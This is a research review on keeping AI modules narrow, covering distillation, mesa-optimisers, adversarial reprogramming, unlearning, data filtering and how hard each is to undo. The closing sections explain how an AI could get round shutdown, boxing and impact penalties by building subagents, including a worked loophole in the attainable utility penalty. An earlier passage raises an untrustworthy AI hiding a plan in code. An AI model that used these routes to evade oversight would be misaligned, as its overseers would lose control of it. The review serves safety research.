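The tests cover many subjects, and a candidate takes them only after studying suitable lessons. It must therefore be able to learn, but building in anything the lessons would teach wastes space. Vocabulary is the clearest example. A list of English or Klingon words takes up a lot of room because the words can't be worked out from general principles, and a teacher can easily supply it later. The same goes for history, biology and the parts of chemistry that depend on measured quantities such as the mass of the electron. That leaves roughly logic, mathematics, statistics and computer science to build in.

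Drexler expects the shrinking to remove plans as well, since a detailed plan for acting on the outside world has to contain facts about that world. An untrustworthy AI might hide a plan inside code that the tests require. Drexler answers that the AI doing the rewriting could replace such code with new, compact code without having to understand the original. This helps only if the rewriting AI is not hiding something too. Drexler therefore assumes that people can do all this before their AIs become dangerous, or can go back to an earlier saved version and start again.

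The distilled AI knows very little but can learn almost anything, including how to improve itself. Drexler compares it to an infant, which we call intelligent because of its ability to learn rather than its competence.

People then make several copies of the learner and teach each one a different subject from lessons they have checked. Drexler calls this knowledge metering. A copy that will design hypersonic aircraft learns about structures, heat and airflow, but not about language, politics or geophysics. But a good learner can infer things that nobody taught it. An aircraft specification reveals the strength of gravity, the density of the air and, if there are seats, the size of the passengers. He thinks the limits of inference will be clear in some subjects, but "extraordinarily hard to judge" for informal knowledge about the world.

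Next, the AI shrinks each specialist again, this time using tests only from that specialist's own subject. If those tests don't require further learning, the specialist no longer needs the ability to learn, and Drexler expects the resulting system to lack it. This second distillation is the step that matches Armstrong's remedy, and it works only if the shortest program for the subject is narrow.

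Whether a short module is narrow depends largely on how length is measured. Drexler suggests measuring the length of a description in a high-level programming language, which could call on a library of ready-made algorithms. Ten bits are enough to pick any algorithm from a library of 1,024. Calling a general planner from the library would then add no more to the module's length than calling a routine for sorting lists, so the choice of algorithms in the library partly determines how general the shortest module will be.

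Finally, each specialist returns to the same saved state after every task. Drexler also describes a looser version, in which a separate catalogue stores finished theorems, circuits or designs in a standard form. The whole system can then improve at its subject while the specialists retain nothing between tasks.

A specialist can be a risk even when it isn't combined with others. Drexler also concedes that circuit design and strategic planning lie on a single continuum of working out how to reach a goal. A specialist in circuit design may therefore be more capable of strategic planning than its curriculum suggests.

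### Noughts and crosses

Noughts and crosses shows how the shortest program for one task might also be able to do others. The game has 5,478 possible positions, including the empty board. A program can play perfectly by storing a good move for each one. Four bits are enough to identify one of nine squares, so the moves take 5,478 × 4 = 21,912 bits.

A program can also work out its moves by searching the game tree, which contains every way the game could continue. It gives each position p a value for the player whose turn it is:

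- If the game is over, value(p) is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
- Otherwise, value(p) is the largest −value(q) among all the positions q that one move can reach.

The minus sign is there because a position that is good for one player is equally bad for the other. The program then makes the move with the largest −value(q). This takes only a few lines of code, plus a few for the rules of the game. If the whole program is 300 characters at 8 bits each, it takes up 2,400 bits, about a ninth as much as the table.

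Only the rules in the search program are specific to noughts and crosses. If someone replaced them with the rules of Connect Four, the same search would play Connect Four. If three in a row lost the game instead of winning it, changing one sign would fix the search program, while much of the table would be wrong. A designer who asks for the shortest perfect player might therefore get a program that has most of what it needs to play many other games. Armstrong's distance requirement would count against this program, but the demand for brevity favours it.

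The table can be shortened, because many positions are rotations or reflections of each other and only 765 are essentially different. Storing a move for each would take 3,060 bits, plus some code for rotating and reflecting the board. A short list of rules can also produce perfect play. In 1972, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, the economist who introduced satisficing, used a list of eight, which starts with completing a row if possible and ends with taking an empty side square. Such a list might be about as short as the search program, and it would be of little use in other games.

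The search program's size advantage is much greater in larger games. Connect Four has 4,531,985,219,092 positions. Three bits are enough to specify one of its seven columns, so a table with a move for every position would take up about 1.7 terabytes. The search program needs only a few new lines for the rules.

Keeping the search program short makes it slower. Before its first move in noughts and crosses, it goes through all 255,168 possible games, which takes a modern computer very little time. Connect Four has roughly 10²¹ possible games. At a billion games a second, the first move would take about 30,000 years. A program fast enough to play Connect Four has to be longer, with code that stores some results or skips most of the game tree.

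### Search as a form of compression

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) look at the same trade-off in trained networks. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally. By this definition, a bottle cap isn't an optimiser, although the person who designed it is. Training is an optimiser because it searches for good network weights. It may sometimes produce a network that is itself an optimiser, which they call a mesa-optimiser.

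They think that a preference for short programs makes this more likely. In their example, a program is trained on only one long, complicated maze. It receives the maze as input and must output a path through it. If the path passes 10,000 junctions, each with three ways onward, storing the correct turns takes about 10,000 × 1.58 = 15,800 bits. A program that can solve any maze might take only 2,000 bits. If training selects strongly for short programs, it might therefore produce a general maze solver from a single maze.

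Varied tasks push in the same direction. Hubinger and colleagues model this with a training process that has a total amount of optimisation P to spend, measured in bits. Some of it can go into making a network that does x bits of searching on each task, at a cost of f(x). The rest goes into tuning the network for N kinds of task, each of which needs a completely different strategy. The optimisation applied to each kind of task is then

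(P − f(x))/N + x.

Suppose that P = 1,000 and f(x) = x². With one kind of task, the best x is only 0.5, so nearly all of P goes into tuning. With 60 kinds, the best x is 30, and each kind gets 100/60 + 30 ≈ 31.7 bits, compared with 1,000/60 ≈ 16.7 without any search. This f(x) is invented, and Hubinger and colleagues call their formula a toy model. But the formula supports Drexler's use of focused lessons, since internal search is less useful when N is small.

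A limit on running time discourages search, because a network that must answer quickly has to rely on rules worked out during training. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest that penalties on program length favour mesa-optimisers, while penalties on running time disfavour them. They also conjecture, speculatively, that the smallest Boolean circuit (a network of simple logical operations) that solves a problem is never a mesa-optimiser. A circuit has no loops, so each repeated step needs its own components, and a long search makes the circuit large. A designer who limited circuit size instead of program length might therefore get narrower modules.

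The time limit has to be in actual seconds or steps. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes one procedure that accepts an exact specification of any problem. It spends 10% of its time searching proofs for programs that provably solve the problem within a known time bound. It spends another 10% calculating those bounds for the input at hand, and the remaining 80% running the program with the lowest bound so far. If the bounds are quick to calculate, on large enough inputs the procedure takes at most about five times as long as the fastest program that provably solves the problem.

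Hutter's procedure stays the same from one problem to the next, except for the specification it is given. Hutter concludes that the fastest program for a function is also among the shortest programs that provably compute it. So a designer who looks only at how running time grows with input size could end up with a general problem solver, even after asking for speed. But the procedure also adds a fixed number of steps, whatever the input size, and in Hutter's bound this number more than doubles with every extra bit of proof. A proof of 1,000 bits adds more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, so any limit in seconds would exclude this procedure.

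Even a mesa-optimiser can be narrow. A program that searches for routes through mazes can't plan a bank robbery, because it has no model of banks or people. Brevity may favour search, but a general intelligence also needs broad knowledge or the ability to acquire it. Drexler's controls on knowledge partly address this, as does returning the module to a saved state. Hubinger and colleagues expect memory to make internal search easier, and say a network that kept information between episodes could do more long-term learning.

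Armstrong's parser is a harder case than a maze solver. People pursue goals, so predicting what they will do or mean may require some reasoning about how goals lead to actions. Hubinger and colleagues think that a system with this ability could probably use the same machinery to pursue goals itself. They suggest that the ability might help with any data that people produced, which includes nearly all text. If they are right, a short theorem prover is more likely to be narrow than a short parser.

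### Programs with bounded loops

Armstrong's suggestion that the AI present a module's input–output map with clear "for" loops, whose repetitions are fixed in advance, sounds like a stronger restriction than brevity. But a program of this kind can still run any other program p for a limited time:

for i = 1 to n: carry out the next instruction of p, unless p has already finished.

Carrying out one instruction means reading a little memory, changing it and moving to the next instruction, none of which needs an unbounded loop. Suppose the loop's limit, n, is 10¹⁹. A computer that carries out a billion instructions a second would take more than 300 years to reach it. The loop can therefore run any general intelligence that can do something useful on such a computer within 300 years.

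A footnote by Hutter describes a general agent that fits this restriction. The agent does better than any other agent limited to time t and a program of l bits, and its own computation time is on the order of t × 2ˡ. For any fixed t and l, bounded loops are enough to run it. It is too slow to be practical, since even l = 100 multiplies the time by about 10³⁰. Language models are a more practical example. If the text's length is limited, a model produces its answer with a limited number of additions and multiplications, which bounded loops can carry out.

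In each case the loops are simple, and the complexity is in the data they work on, such as p or the model's weights. A requirement for clear loops would also have to cover that data. Nobody can read a language model's weights the way they read a short program, so a strict version of the requirement would exclude today's models for being opaque rather than for being general.

Armstrong also wanted to check that the input–output map is about as complex as the task. This check can't distinguish the two noughts and crosses programs if they choose the same moves, because their maps are then identical. It would help more to record the search program's move in every position and use only the resulting table, which would be longer than the program but couldn't play anything else. Armstrong's idea of lengthening a module to make it more transparent might have a similar effect.

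Listing the output for every input is possible only when there are few inputs. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰ strings of ten words. Even if only a tiny share are sensible sentences, nobody could write out a parser as a table.

### Noise, unfamiliar cases and partial accuracy

Noise can favour either kind of program, depending on where it occurs. Damage to the module itself can favour the table, because a table with one wrong entry still plays perfectly in every game that avoids that position, whereas a search program with one wrong sign may play to lose. But the designer could store three copies of the search program and follow the majority. Three copies take 7,200 bits, a third of the full table, so requiring the module to be both robust and short may again favour the general program.

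Changes to the data are more likely to reward general ability. The usual protection against overfitting is to test a program on cases it hasn't seen. If a table covers 5,000 positions and the test uses the other 478, the table fails and the search program passes. That result is sensible if the aim is to play noughts and crosses well. But if the designer also varies the rules, the test starts to favour programs that can play many games. Armstrong warned about this push towards general abilities in *Intelligence modules*. To avoid it, the designer has to decide beforehand which variations belong to the task.

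He also wanted a module to cope when the same information arrives in a very different form, but to do worse if the world were different. A game illustrates how hard it is to get both. Two players take turns choosing numbers from 1 to 9, without repeating any, and the first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. The numbers can be arranged in a three-by-three square whose rows, columns and diagonals are exactly the winning sets, so the game is equivalent to noughts and crosses.

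An ideal narrow module would play the number game but not Connect Four. The table can play neither, while the search program can play both if it receives the rules. A designer could make the table meet this standard by adding a translator that turns numbers into squares, but this works only for disguises the designer has thought of. To recognize the game in any disguise, a module would need to work out for itself how a new description corresponds to an old one, which is a fairly general ability.

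Asking for statistical accuracy at least lets the designer accept a less capable module. *A Tilted Bowl Is Not a Slippery Slope* (2026) gives an example from small networks that solve puzzles by applying the same layers repeatedly. The maze network, with 6.82 million parameters, solved 86.8% of mazes completely and got 99.5% of individual cells right. A distilled version with 855,000 parameters and no repetition solved no mazes but still got 87.3% of cells right.

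A designer who required 85% of the cells to be correct could use the small network, even though it seems to have lost the ability to find a whole route. The large network would also meet that requirement. The results on Sudoku were similar, with the share of complete solutions falling from 69.1% to zero and the share of correct cells from 87.5% to 54.8%.

How the designer shrinks a network matters too. Pruning, which removes parts of a network, also left the puzzle networks unable to solve anything when it removed 25% of each one. Quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely, did not destroy their ability. A quantised network takes up fewer bits and can be just as general as before.

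### Making a narrow network from a general one

The best direct evidence on narrowing comes from Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*. They first asked whether a network can learn a narrow skill from examples of that skill alone. Their artificial task uses strings of bits. Some control bits specify groups of the other bits, and the network must determine whether those groups together contain an odd or even number of 1s. The main experiment used four groups of four bits. A simple problem involved one group, and a composite problem involved all four.

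They trained 40 networks on a mixture of the simple and composite problems, and 27 learned the composite skill within two billion examples, typically needing no more than 200 million. They then trained 40 networks on composite problems only, and none learned the skill within two billion examples. The networks with mixed training probably learn to handle each group first and then combine the four answers, so they never have to discover a rule about sixteen bits at once. Networks with two hidden layers learned much faster than networks with one, which fits this explanation.

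This suggests that training a narrow module from scratch may sometimes fail, and that a developer may need broader training to get a particular skill. But the broader training here consisted only of the skill's components, so a developer who knew them could teach those and leave out everything else. Michaud and colleagues also call the task fairly contrived, and point out that self-driving cars don't have to learn from large amounts of text.

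They next tested whether they could keep one skill and remove another. They trained networks on two separate composite skills, each with its own three groups of three bits. To prune a network, they measured how much removing each neuron changed the network's performance on the skill they wanted to keep, and removed the least important neurons first. They then trained the network a little more to help it recover. Often, after they had pruned as much as they could without losing the wanted skill, they could still recover some of the unwanted one. The two skills shared neurons, and the amount of overlap varied a lot between networks.

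A penalty on the size of the network worked better. For each neuron, they took the square root of the sum of its squared weights, so a neuron with weights of 3 and 4 would count as 5. They then trained the network to keep the total across all neurons low while performing the wanted skill, which pushes whole neurons towards zero. Afterwards, they could prune the network further without losing the wanted skill, and could not recover the unwanted one at any level of pruning. This is encouraging for Drexler's second distillation, because pressure to be small made a network narrower when the training data came only from the wanted task. However, the networks were tiny and the skills were unusually easy to tell apart.

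Michaud and colleagues then tried a more natural task. They started with a network with two layers of 1,200 neurons that recognised handwritten digits, and tried to make a small one that recognised only even digits with 97% accuracy. Pruning the large network produced smaller networks and needed fewer examples than training a new one from scratch or by distillation. Distillation here meant training a small network to imitate the large one's outputs, rather than having an AI rewrite a program as Drexler imagined. With fewer than 25 hidden neurons, only pruning consistently reached 97% accuracy.

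They also specialised Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, in predicting Python code. Pruning it and then retraining it on Python worked better than training a new model from scratch or distilling a larger one. But removing parts at random worked about as well as removing the parts that seemed least important for Python. In one comparison, both versions recovered to almost exactly the original model's error. If the model had one set of neurons for Python and another for everything else, choosing carefully should have helped. Their estimate of importance may have been too crude, particularly for the channels that carry information between layers, where it hardly agreed with the measured effect of removing them.

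Neither experiment shows that the smaller network was narrow. Michaud and colleagues didn't test the digit networks on odd digits or the pruned language models on anything except Python, and they name this as a limitation. A smaller network that is good at Python can still have many other abilities.

*Pruning General Large Language Models into Customized Expert Models* (2025) suggests that a model pruned for specialised work can stay fairly general. In one case, its method kept the model good at specialised work and reduced its average score on general tests from 64.1 to 51.4, about 80% of the original. Three other pruning methods reduced the general score to between 17.7 and 22.3, but in most cases they also seriously damaged the specialised skills.

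How far developers can narrow a model probably depends on where its general ability comes from. Michaud and colleagues describe two possibilities. The model may have learned a huge number of separate skills, like a large collection of tables, and developers should then in principle be able to keep only the skills they need. Or its abilities may come from a single algorithm, like the game-tree search. A specialist as good as the original would then have to contain that algorithm, however much knowledge the developers removed.

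## What it takes to repurpose a trained network

Nobody can calculate how many bits separate a module from a general intelligence, but researchers can repurpose a real network and measure the data, computing or training steps it needs before it does something its makers didn't intend. *Self-Destructing Models* (2022), by Peter Henderson and colleagues, is an early statement of the aim behind much of this work. It argues that because anyone who has a general-purpose model can adapt it to almost any harmful use, the developer should try to increase the computing, data and talent needed to do so, while keeping the model useful for its original job.

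As with the count of bits, the measured effort is only an upper limit, because somebody else may find an easier way. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, point out that anyone with enough computing power can train a new model from scratch, so a developer who changes a model's weights can make recovering an ability harder but never impossible.

### New inputs

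Some methods change only a network's input, not its weights. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) made six networks that sorted photographs into a thousand categories do other tasks. They surrounded each small image from a new task with a pattern computed for that task, using the same pattern for every image. Ten of the old categories stood for the ten possible answers, so "white shark" could mean that the image contained three squares.

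| New task | Accuracy of the six networks |
|---|---|
| Counting up to ten squares | 97.6–99.99% |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 95.0–97.5% |
| Recognising digits with their pixels shuffled | 96.8–97.2% |
| Sorting small photographs into ten categories | 58.6–69.1% |

Guessing would be right about 10% of the time. Finding a pattern took between 60,000 and 300,000 training steps and required access to the network's weights. After that, each use added almost no computation beyond running the network itself. Training a network on deliberately misleading images, a common defence, hardly helped.

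Networks with random weights were much harder to repurpose. On the digits, five of the six reached only 10–45%, although the sixth reached 93%. Training on photographs therefore seems to leave something useful for other tasks, even when the digits have been shuffled so that they no longer resemble photographs. But Elsayed and colleagues also suggest that the random weights may simply have been badly scaled. *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (2022) describes later work that repurposed networks across different kinds of data. It quotes a 2021 paper as finding that the method usually fails on untrained networks, and treats the effect of training as a central open question.

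A simple enough module is immune to this method. In a linear model, the output is

(weights × image) + (weights × pattern).

The second term is the same for every image, so the pattern can shift the model's output towards one answer but can't change how the model processes the image. A network needs some non-linear steps for one part of its input to change how it processes another.

The output also limits what such a network can do. A choice among a thousand categories carries at most about ten bits, so an image classifier can't write out a plan in one answer, whatever pattern surrounds the image. The new tasks were all small classification tasks too, so the networks only moved from one narrow task to another. On the hardest task, the repurposed networks did about as well as an ordinary fully connected network would, so somebody with the training data could have built a substitute.

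### A changed goal

In 2022, Urbina and co-authors reported that inverting the toxicity score in a drug-discovery model made it favour toxic molecules instead of avoiding them.

A system of this kind has one part that proposes candidates and another that scores them. The scoring part has to detect harm to steer the search away from it, so reversing the order of the scores steers the search towards harm. This can take as little as changing a single sign, the same change that made the noughts-and-crosses program play to lose.

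A scoring module that does its job well can't meet Armstrong's seed requirement, that a module be of little use to an AI with the opposite goal. If s(x) is an accurate score for the goal u, then −s(x) is an equally accurate score for −u. Making the module narrower doesn't help, because a system that can only design molecules is still dangerous if it designs harmful ones. It doesn't have to become a general intelligence to do this, so a module could satisfy Armstrong's claim about generality and still be unsafe to release.

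Satisficing is a partial remedy. If a module outputs only whether a candidate is acceptable, someone who reverses its answers gets unacceptable candidates but doesn't learn which are worst. However, honest users also don't learn which candidates are best, and someone who can inspect the module's internals may find a more detailed score there.

### Suppressed abilities

Retraining changes a network's weights. Most experiments on how much retraining it takes to repurpose a network begin with unlearning, which is extra training meant to make a trained model bad at one subject while keeping it good at others.

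Proud and Fram tried to remove the ability to program in Perl, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous skill, from Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. They aimed to at least halve its success at writing working Perl programs, with a drop of no more than ten percentage points in Python and Bash. Editing just one of the model's 36 layers achieved this in all five runs. They then retrained each edited model on eight examples, and all five regained at least half of the Perl ability they had lost.

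Editing more of the model had different drawbacks. In one run that edited every layer, the share of Perl problems solved fell from 45.5% to 11.4% in six training steps, which left almost no chance to stop at the right moment. Other broad edits damaged the model's Bash ability before they had removed enough of its Perl ability.

Changing the question could also reveal what a model still knew. Two models that refused to answer any of 159 geography questions could still judge suggested answers. When the correct answer was among the suggestions, they picked it 90.8% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the original model. The suggestions came from a weaker model whose own most common answers were correct about as often overall as the two models' choices, so someone who only wanted the answers could have asked the weaker model instead.

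Unlearning can fail even when a model ends up behaving almost exactly like one that never learned the subject. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small language model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages, until there was almost no difference between them. When they retrained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. The same thing happened with arithmetic models that were meant to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division.

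The result was very different when Lee and colleagues trained a network with random starting weights to copy the English-only model. That network then learned Korean about as slowly as the model it had copied. So two networks with nearly the same outputs can need very different amounts of training to gain an ability, depending on the weights they started from.

In practice, a developer won't have a perfect model to copy, so Lee and colleagues used three standard unlearning methods to suppress an ability and trained fresh networks to copy the suppressed models. These networks also relearned the ability much more slowly than the suppressed models did, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen the subject. How thoroughly the ability was first suppressed mattered. In the arithmetic experiment, the method with the weakest result had produced a suppressed model that still got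 6.8% of the unwanted problems right, against 1.3% for the best suppressed model.

This gives some support to Drexler's hope that an AI could replace code that hides a plan without having to understand the code. A network that learns only from a module's outputs has no obvious way to acquire an ability that never affects them. The disguised parser is harder to clean up, because it may use its general intelligence to parse. A new network trained to reproduce that parser's best parses might need to develop much the same ability.

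Training a fresh network is also expensive. Lee and colleagues reduced the cost by damaging the suppressed network and then repairing it, instead of starting again. The damaged network's weights are

(1 − α) × suppressed weights + αβ × random noise,

where α sets how much of the old network to discard and β sets the strength of the noise. They then train the damaged network to copy the suppressed one. A larger α makes the result more resistant to retraining, but the repair takes more computing. At its strongest setting, the method was as resistant as training from scratch on perfectly filtered data, for 60–80% of the computing, and it needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

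The results were weaker on Gemma-2-2B, an existing model from Google. The method slowed relearning, but the model's score on a broad test of knowledge fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much data as the model's original training.

### Knowledge that the network never had

A developer can also keep a subject out of the training data from the start, which is close to Drexler's knowledge metering. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this on a fairly large scale in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Some of the models never saw documents that a filter had linked to biological threats. The researchers tested the models on related but fairly harmless knowledge. The strongest filter removed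 about 8.4% of documents in the main phase of training, and the researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities.

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens about the missing subject. Earlier safeguards, added after the main training, consistently fail within several hundred steps or fewer. But O'Brien and colleagues write that 300 million tokens is "not a very large amount". It is about 0.05% of the text in the original training, and a person who can run a hundred steps can probably run several thousand. The researchers expect good data to be the scarcer resource. Their retraining text came from a project that had spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests.

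The filtered models did well when a question came with a passage that contained the answer, because they lacked the facts but could still read and apply them. Another safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of the subject, made this harder, but no combination of defences withstood retraining and supplied passages together. Controlling what a module knows therefore does little to limit it unless somebody also controls its inputs.

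Filtering also seems to work poorly against general tendencies, such as writing toxic text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a small part of the training data, while a model can show a tendency without any precise knowledge. If they are right, their result may not extend to planning, because people write about plans in novels, news reports, recipes and software manuals. No filter could remove planning without removing most of the text.

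Even factual subjects get past filters. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives the example of GPT-2, an early language model that learned some basic French from stray phrases in English documents. Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens as well as whole documents, using medicine as the unwanted subject. With token filtering, their largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

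They also compared how many tokens it took to restore a model's knowledge of medicine. A model trained with the strictest token filtering needed 13 times as many as one that had learned medicine and then unlearned it, but a model trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many. So trying to filter a subject out of the training data does not always make it much harder to restore than unlearning it does. The difference depends on how much the filter missed.

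Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, found a larger gap with a model of 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. After unlearning biology, the model needed 13 million tokens to relearn it. A model trained without the biology articles needed 85 million, and one trained without the articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment as well needed 92 million.

Their own method is more like Armstrong's idea of separate pieces. They reserved a small part of the network for biology, let articles labelled as biology change only that part, and deleted it after training. The remaining network also needed 92 million tokens to relearn biology, although training it to the same general performance had taken about 6% more computing.

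The method tolerates some mistakes in labelling. In smaller experiments, where the unwanted subject was Spanish, training on unlabelled Spanish text still changed mainly the reserved part. This suggests that training can help keep a piece of a network separate once the developer has marked it out. But that piece contained knowledge of one subject, and the rest of the network was still a general language model.

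### Resisting a subject during training

The strongest recent result comes from combining filtering with suppression during training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the most heavily medical documents, which made up 20% of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of the removed documents for one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. To measure resistance to retraining, they trained each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as a model trained on all the text.

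The table gives how many million tokens this took. The "suppression afterwards" models are filtered models that went through unlearning after training.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Filtering and suppression afterwards | Token filtering | Filtering and suppression during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
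| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, suppression during training raised the effort needed to repurpose it about twentyfold compared with document filtering, while suppression after training raised it by only about half. The advantage of suppressing during training grew with model size. This would matter a great deal if the trend continued, but the experiment stopped at about a billion parameters and covered only medicine.

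The 2.09 million tokens are still only about 0.01% of the text used to train the model, and retraining eventually undid every method. However, predicting medical papers and answering medical questions are different abilities. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the retraining well past this point, the model with suppression still did worse on the questions than the model with document filtering alone, and about as well as the model with token filtering. A developer who looks only at the token counts in the table might underestimate some defences.

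Resistance can also disappear with longer training. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) found in *A Few Steps Further* that this happened to most of the resistance they measured when they tested defences that protect a model's refusals rather than remove its knowledge.

The methods are hard to rank across studies. Undoing filtering took 85 million tokens in one experiment and 0.1 million in another, but the experiments used different models, texts and standards for recovery. *TamperBench* (2026) argues that the field lacks reproducible and realistic evaluation, so it compares 21 models under the same set of attacks.

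Small technical choices can mislead a tester too. Proud and Fram found that storing the weights less precisely erased about 82% of the recovery from their gentlest retraining, but very little of the recovery from stronger retraining. A tester who stored the weights this way and tried only the gentlest retraining might have reported that the defence worked.

### From a missing subject to general ability

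Nearly all of this evidence comes from general language models that lack one subject. A model that lacks medical knowledge can still read, write and work with unfamiliar facts, so retraining only has to add the medical knowledge. A narrow parser would need almost everything else too, including broad knowledge, the ability to plan and perhaps the ability to learn. The amount of training a general model needs to learn medicine is therefore very weak evidence of how much a parser would need to become general.

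These models would badly fail Armstrong's seed requirement. Glarou and Jaggi's largest models each trained on roughly 20 billion tokens. Someone who wanted a general model with medical knowledge could start from the most resistant one and add about 2 million tokens, and the others would need even less. Starting from the most resistant model would still save 99.99% of the training text.

The experiments with Perl and multiplication are a little more relevant, because they concern skills instead of facts. But the models kept their ability to use Python and to add, which have a lot in common with the skills they lost. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) comes closer to Armstrong's concern, though it is still about adding a particular ability to a language model. It examines whether a developer can stop a released model from learning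 a new ability from data that the developer has never seen.

A direct test would be to try to train a narrow network into a general one, then do the same with a randomly initialized network of the same size. The module's contribution would be the difference between the two training runs, measured in tokens or money instead of bits.

A very small module would probably save little work for someone trying to turn it into a general intelligence. A network with a few thousand parameters is too small to hold the abilities of a general language model, and retraining doesn't add capacity, so they would have to add most of the final system. This limit doesn't depend on the module's goal or how it is trained, which makes it more reliable than a penalty in the goal.

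It is much harder to predict how a large module could be repurposed. The image classifiers were useful for shuffled digits, which looked nothing like their training data. A parser with billions of parameters, trained on a wide range of text, might contain much more that a general intelligence could use, even if it had only ever produced parses.

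## Limited parts that create or add up to an unlimited system

A module can also lead to a general intelligence without changing. It can build one, or people can connect it to other modules and get general ability from the whole set.

### Building another agent

Armstrong argued in *The subagent problem is really hard* (2015) that the real difficulty in switching off an AI is the subagents it may already have created, which are other agents that act for it. People can install an off switch and may even be able to make the AI willing to let them press it, but that may not stop the subagents. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives the example of copies of an agent's source code on other machines, which may keep running after people shut down the original.

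The same method gets around many other restrictions. An AI limited to a fixed number of computer cycles can use them to build a subagent without that limit. A boxed AI can stay in its box while it plans the release of an unboxed copy. A satisficer can meet its threshold by building a maximiser. Unlike a satisficer that rewrites itself, this one doesn't change, so an inspector would afterwards find the same program and threshold.

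To forbid subagents, a designer would need to define them, and Armstrong thought this almost impossible. A corporation might count, as might an employee or a thousand pieces of code on different computers that occasionally communicate. A pile of rocks with water running through it could be conceptual art or a slow computer. His best idea was to look for intelligences that react to events and can plan. For example, a meteor heading for Earth should have a large effect on the future, but the effect will be small if such an intelligence is around to divert it. But an AI that knew this definition would build subagents that don't react that way.

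Impact penalties seemed to offer a way around the problem. Armstrong pointed out that they are meant to keep an AI from having much influence by any route, though they don't stop it from creating subagents or make it destroy them. He thought the most promising version was the one that rewards an AI for being undetectable later, since a surviving subagent would be a trace of it. But he worried that any gap in the definition of influence would leave dangerous subagents behind.

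A truly narrow module can't design another agent. One commenter suggested keeping AIs unable to do so by denying them access to their own source code. The reply was that this adds one more thing that can fail, and that a world with AI in it will have plenty of tools for building more AI. The second point looks even stronger now, because a module with internet access could download a general model without knowing how to build one.

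### A loophole in the attainable utility penalty

In 2020, Armstrong found a serious flaw in the attainable utility penalty, which lowers an agent's reward when its ability to reach certain auxiliary goals changes. His clearest example is in *Appendix*, a post on how a subagent could get powerful.

A robot, A, moves around a grid and gets a reward when any robot presses a blue button at the end of a very long corridor. Alcoves along the corridor contain teleporters. A robot that reaches one can jump to any square from then on, which represents becoming very powerful. The only auxiliary goal is to stand on a red button that no robot can reach on foot, so A's score for that goal depends on how quickly it can get to a teleporter.

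Suppose standing on the red button is worth 1, and each turn of delay takes 10% off the value of any reward. A starts two moves from a teleporter and needs a third turn to jump, so its score is 0.9³ = 0.729. One step closer, the score would be 0.81, and one step further, about 0.656. With a heavy enough penalty, A always stays two moves from the nearest teleporter. It can still reach the blue button by zigzagging down the corridor, so up to this point the penalty works well.

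Now suppose that A can build a second robot, SA, from parts lying nearby. While building it, A stays two moves from a teleporter, which is still its fastest route to the red button, so its score remains 0.729 and it incurs no penalty. A then switches SA on and does nothing for ever. SA goes straight to the teleporter and jumps to the blue button. If walking to the blue button would have taken 100 turns and building SA takes 10, the reward arrives after 13 turns, when it is worth about 0.25. After 100 turns it would have been worth about 0.00003.

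The penalty doesn't cover SA because its calculation assumes that A starts pursuing the red button while SA keeps following its existing program. Armstrong's longer post, *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, compares such a subagent to a boulder rolling past a button, since programming keeps the subagent from turning aside just as momentum does the boulder. A designer who wanted to count what SA could do with a different goal would first have to decide which objects have goals, and that leads back to the problem of defining a subagent.

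A also has to give up control of SA. If SA obeyed orders, A could have SA carry it to the red button almost at once, and A's score would rise. The penalty therefore gives A a reason to create a powerful agent that A can't control, which seems worse than the ordinary growth in power the penalty was supposed to prevent.

How free the subagent SA is depends on the baseline. If the designer compares each of A's actions with doing nothing at that moment, A incurs no penalty once it stops acting, so SA is unrestricted. If the designer instead compares the world with one in which A never acted, SA can't set off the reward for the red button, because A could then collect that reward just by waiting, which would raise A's score. SA can still gain the power to change certain things, which A had to avoid, as long as it doesn't change them. Armstrong likens this weaker rule to the measure that tracks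 a huge number of facts about the world. That measure counts changes no matter who makes them, so A shouldn't be able to escape it by using a subagent.

Penalties for losing ability are harder to evade through a subagent. Suppose A can make SA mobile only by giving it A's own legs. A can then no longer walk anywhere, so its score falls and it incurs the penalty. Armstrong concluded that subagents let an agent become stronger than the penalty allows but not weaker. This is unfortunate for modules, because people would want to limit their strength.

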